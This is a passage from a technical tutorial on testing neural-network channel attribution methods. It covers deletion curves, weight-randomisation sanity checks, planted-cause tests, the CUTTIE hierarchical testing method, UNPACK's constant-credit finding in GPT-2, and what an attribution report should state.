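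Deletion can also test whether a channel list and a saliency map together are an adequate summary. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) does this for input channels, such as the colour bands of satellite images. It removes single cells (one channel in one region) in order of their scores and, separately, whole channels in order of their summed scores. It then repeats the cell test with a simplified table, made by multiplying one list of channel values by one map, so that every channel has the same map apart from its size and sign. If this table ranked the cells as well as the full one, the individual cell scores would add little to the ranking.

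A good deletion curve supports the order of the scores but not their size, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the curve unchanged. To test their size, one can remove many random groups of channels and plot the measured change in the target against the sum of each group's scores. The points should lie near the line where the two are equal. A high correlation isn't enough, because multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change it either.

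### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to check explanations without removing anything. If an explanation reflects what the network learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change it. They randomised Inception-v3 in 17 stages, from the output down, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals.

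Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The results for input times gradient and integrated gradients depended on how the scores were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The input is part of the product, so its outline remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

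In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Input times gradient still showed the shape of the object, though many of the scores changed sign.

For channel attribution, it makes sense to randomise only the layers above the one being scored. Randomising the layers below would change what each channel detects, so the scores before and after would describe different detectors. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the activations unchanged, so a ranking by activation would stay the same and fail the test, while signed contributions should change completely.

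Randomising a network's weights may change the sizes of channel scores much less than their signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that strongly active channels will probably still contribute strongly after randomisation. If two channels feed one neuron through random weights drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, and one channel is five times as active as the other, the more active channel makes the larger contribution in absolute value about 87 per cent of the time. Comparisons of scores before and after randomisation should therefore use signed scores.

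Skip connections also limit how much the scores should change when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. Accurate scores should stay similar then too.

Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that the scores are right, since random numbers would pass easily. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on randomisation, yet beat gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the highest-scoring parts of the image. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass.

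The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed the check because they highlighted that object in the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

### Changing the settings and the image

Stability is easy to test by repeating the calculation. Doubling the number of steps should barely change the scores. Shifting the photograph by a pixel or brightening it slightly should also barely change them, as long as the logit and the activations stay nearly the same. It isn't a concern if two channels that score 2.1 and 2.0 swap places. But if a channel drops from first place to fortieth after a one-pixel shift, its score shouldn't be used to explain the classification.

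Changing the baseline, however, changes what the scores measure, as in the earlier dark-fur channel example. A conclusion that holds for only one baseline should be stated as a comparison with that baseline.

Less visible settings can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues' own method, UNPACK, limits how much a score can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Without the limit, its rankings were faithful for 53 per cent of 15 test prompts, which is close to chance. With each of the seven limits they tried, the rankings were faithful for all 15.

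Stable scores can still be wrong. A channel's weight for a class, for example, stays the same even when the channel doesn't fire.

### Planting a known cause

The remaining check is to build a case where part of the answer is known. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) does this for positions in an image. It puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passes each through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three photographs then cannot affect the score being explained, so any contribution assigned to them is an error.

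Another test put two images of the same class in opposite corners of a grid. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly in the bottom right, although only the butterfly in the top left could have affected the score. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, so it gives a butterfly detector the same weight everywhere and highlights every place the detector fires. Gradient times activation at the same layer would give the bottom-right butterfly a score of exactly zero, because the gradient there is zero.

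A similar test for channels would disconnect some of them from all the layers above. Their true contribution would then be zero, so a ranking by activation would fail if any of them fired strongly. But any method that multiplies by the gradient would pass automatically, however badly it scored the remaining channels.

In a harder test, the experimenter plants a feature in the training images, such as the black border that Achtibat and colleagues used. The experimenter then knows what the network relies on, but still has to find out which channels represent it. Planted features tend to be simple and strong, so a method that finds a thick border may miss a faint texture spread over twenty channels.

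### The dispute over reliability

By 2018, several groups had questioned whether saliency methods could be trusted. Adebayo and colleagues reported failures they had found and cited papers by Ghorbani and others and by Kindermans and others, which showed that saliency maps can be manipulated. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that many attribution methods appeared unreliable. It also raised a deeper concern that, in a nonlinear network, the scores might depend mostly on the path chosen from the baseline.

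Olah and colleagues replied that this isn't a concern between neighbouring layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they gave no measurements but wrote that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output was "much more consistent" than attribution to the input.

The evidence that the scores are right is strongest for the very end of the network. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) adapted the deletion and insertion tests to concepts in hidden layers. They proved that at the penultimate layer, input times gradient, integrated gradients and two removal methods all get the best possible results on these tests. As in the invented example, only a linear step remains, so removing one unit doesn't change the effect of another,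 and no order can do better than ranking by contribution.

The evidence for earlier layers is less direct:

- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that estimates of concept importance became more faithful towards the end of the network.
- Herdt and colleagues compared saliency maps from hidden layers with maps computed at the input. A hidden layer gave the best result in six of eight insertion and deletion comparisons.
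- *Decompose the model* (2024) traced concepts between consecutive layers of ResNet-50, and its scores consistently beat random ones on deletion and insertion.

An attribution method applied near the output has less of the network to explain. Rao and colleagues make this point about Grad-CAM, and found that the differences between some methods almost vanished when they applied those methods at the same layer. Good results at a late layer therefore don't show that the method would explain the rest of the network well.

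None of these experiments directly tests the claim by Olah and colleagues for a layer like inception4d, which has three nonlinear modules above it. A direct test would score the pixels and the channels of each layer for the same photographs with several methods and baselines, then measure how well the scores agree and how well they predict the effects of removals. The earlier GoogLeNet results, in which gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing single filters, are encouraging but include no comparison with pixels. The claim is well supported for the last layer, and plausible but largely untested for the middle ones.

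### Chance and correlation: CUTTIE

When a layer has hundreds of channels, some will seem related to a class by chance. If none of 528 channels had a real connection to the class, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 26 of them. A channel with no information of its own about the class can also seem relevant because it fires alongside one that has some.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces a method called CUTTIE to deal with both problems. It looks for units whose scores carry information about the true outcome, such as an image's correct label, beyond what the rest of the layer provides. The scores can be activations or the relevance scores from Concept Relevance Propagation. The procedure has three steps:

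1. On one set of examples, group the units into a tree. The most strongly correlated units join first, and the groups merge until one cluster contains the whole layer.
2. On new examples, test whether the whole layer carries information about the outcome.
3. If it does, test its two branches, and keep going down wherever a test succeeds.

Each test is a conditional independence test. If Y is the outcome, S_C the scores of the units in cluster C and S_rest the scores of all the other units, the hypothesis to reject is

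Y ⊥ S_C | S_rest,

which means that anyone who knows S_rest learns nothing more about Y from S_C. CUTTIE predicts both Y and S_C from S_rest and keeps the prediction errors. If the errors for Y and S_C are correlated, the cluster carries extra information.

Suppose a layer has two nearly identical floppy-ear channels. Neither adds much once the other is known, so each may fail the test individually, but the cluster containing both can still pass. CUTTIE would then report the pair without identifying which channel matters.

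CUTTIE also controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery in the whole tree. For a layer of M units, it accepts a cluster only if

p × M/|C| ≤ α,

where p is the test's p-value, |C| is the number of units in the cluster and α is the permitted error rate. With 32 units and α = 0.05, the threshold for p is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight and about 0.0016 for a single unit.

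The researchers tested CUTTIE on artificial DNA sequences with 32 short patterns, or motifs. The network had one unit to detect each motif. The researchers chose which motifs affected the outcome and which units the network used.

| Units | Motif affects the outcome | Network uses the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | yes | yes |
| 9 to 16 | yes | no |
| 17 to 24 | no | yes |
| 25 to 32 | no | no |

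Over 200 repetitions of each setting, CUTTIE's family-wise error rate stayed close to 5 per cent. With relevance scores in the basic setting, it found units 1 to 8 almost every time once there were at least 2,000 examples. Taking the units with the largest average scores picked at least one wrong unit in nearly every repetition and found only about half of the right ones, even though the researchers supplied the number of units to pick.

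When some units were correlated, testing each unit without accounting for the others also produced a false discovery almost every time. In another setting, where pairs of units had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE found a cluster within almost every pair at all sample sizes, while testing each unit while accounting for all the others needed at least 2,000 examples.

The simple ranking failed, but that doesn't mean its relevance scores were wrong, because units 17 to 24 did contribute to the network's output. It failed because CUTTIE's criterion is the true outcome, and a unit's contribution to the output doesn't show whether the unit reflects a sound reason or a shortcut. A list meant to explain why a network called a photograph a Labrador should include the shortcuts.

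CUTTIE can also flag a shortcut. When it uses relevance scores, it drops units the network doesn't use, because their relevance is always zero. In one setting, units 21 to 24 were correlated with dropped units whose motifs affected the outcome. CUTTIE correctly found that units 21 to 24 carried information about the outcome, although their own motifs had no effect on it.

The researchers also applied CUTTIE to a convolutional network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 types of cell. It selected 112 of the 352 units in five layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5 per cent. Several first-layer units matched known motifs for proteins active in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in the endoderm. These matches are useful independent evidence because the network was given no information about motifs. The other 240 units may still be relevant, since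 the tests may have had too little data to detect them. The researchers haven't tried CUTTIE on an image classifier. Its findings also apply to a population of examples, not to a single photograph.

### Credit that never changes: UNPACK

A component can also score highly for every input, which makes it a poor explanation of the output for any particular one. Chen and colleagues found this with UNPACK, which traces a transformer's output back through its components without gradients. They tested it on sentences that mention Alice and Bob, then repeat Bob's name as he hands someone a drink, and stop before the recipient's name. GPT-2 should complete them with "Alice". Earlier work had identified the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) that detect the repeated name and suppress it.

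They then ran matched sentences in which no name was repeated. The table shows how much of the credit flowing into the name-suppressing heads came from three earlier heads, averaged over 100 sentence pairs.

| Attention head | Name repeated | No name repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 (detects repeats) | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Layer 5, head 5 (detects repeats) | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.9% | 14.4% |

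Based on the first sentence alone, the layer 0 head would rank far above the two heads that detect repetition. Comparing the matched sentences shows that its score has nothing to do with the repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 components act like a bias term, contributing about the same amount whatever the task. Their scores may still be correct, since a component can add to every output, but they don't explain what distinguishes this output from others.

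An image classifier could have the same problem with a channel for overall brightness. The photograph of the dog with painted-over ears, from the attribution patching example, would be a suitable control because the brightness channel would contribute about the same to it as to the original. An unrelated photograph would be a poor control because too much else would differ. Good controls aren't always available, and Chen and colleagues had none for a second task, in which GPT-2 completes a year with a later one.

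### What to report

Readers can judge a channel attribution only if they know how it was made. The entries on the right are an invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer | inception4d, all 528 channels, after the ReLU |
| Target | "Labrador retriever" logit minus "tiger cat" logit |
| Method | integrated gradients on the layer, 50 steps |
| Baseline | every activation in the layer set to zero |
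| Aggregation | sum over positions, with positive and negative totals also shown |
| Share of the total | the ten channels shown have 58% of the absolute contributions |
| Ablation result | setting these ten to zero lowers the target from 6.1 to 1.8; random sets of ten lower it by 0.1 on average |

The share needs a definition because negative contributions can make it misleading. In the deletion example, the ear, snout and eye channels contribute 9 to a net total of 8, or 112.5 per cent. If signs are ignored, they contribute 9 of the 10 units, or 90 per cent. This absolute share can't exceed 100 per cent, and the remainder is the evidence the list leaves out.

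The ablation result should include the replacement value, the size of the random sets and the change predicted from the scores. If the ten channels' scores add up to 4.5 and removing them lowers the target by 4.3, the scores are about the right size for that group. If the target falls by only 0.5, the channels may be redundant or the scores may be wrong. Removing the ten together with their closest substitutes can help show which.
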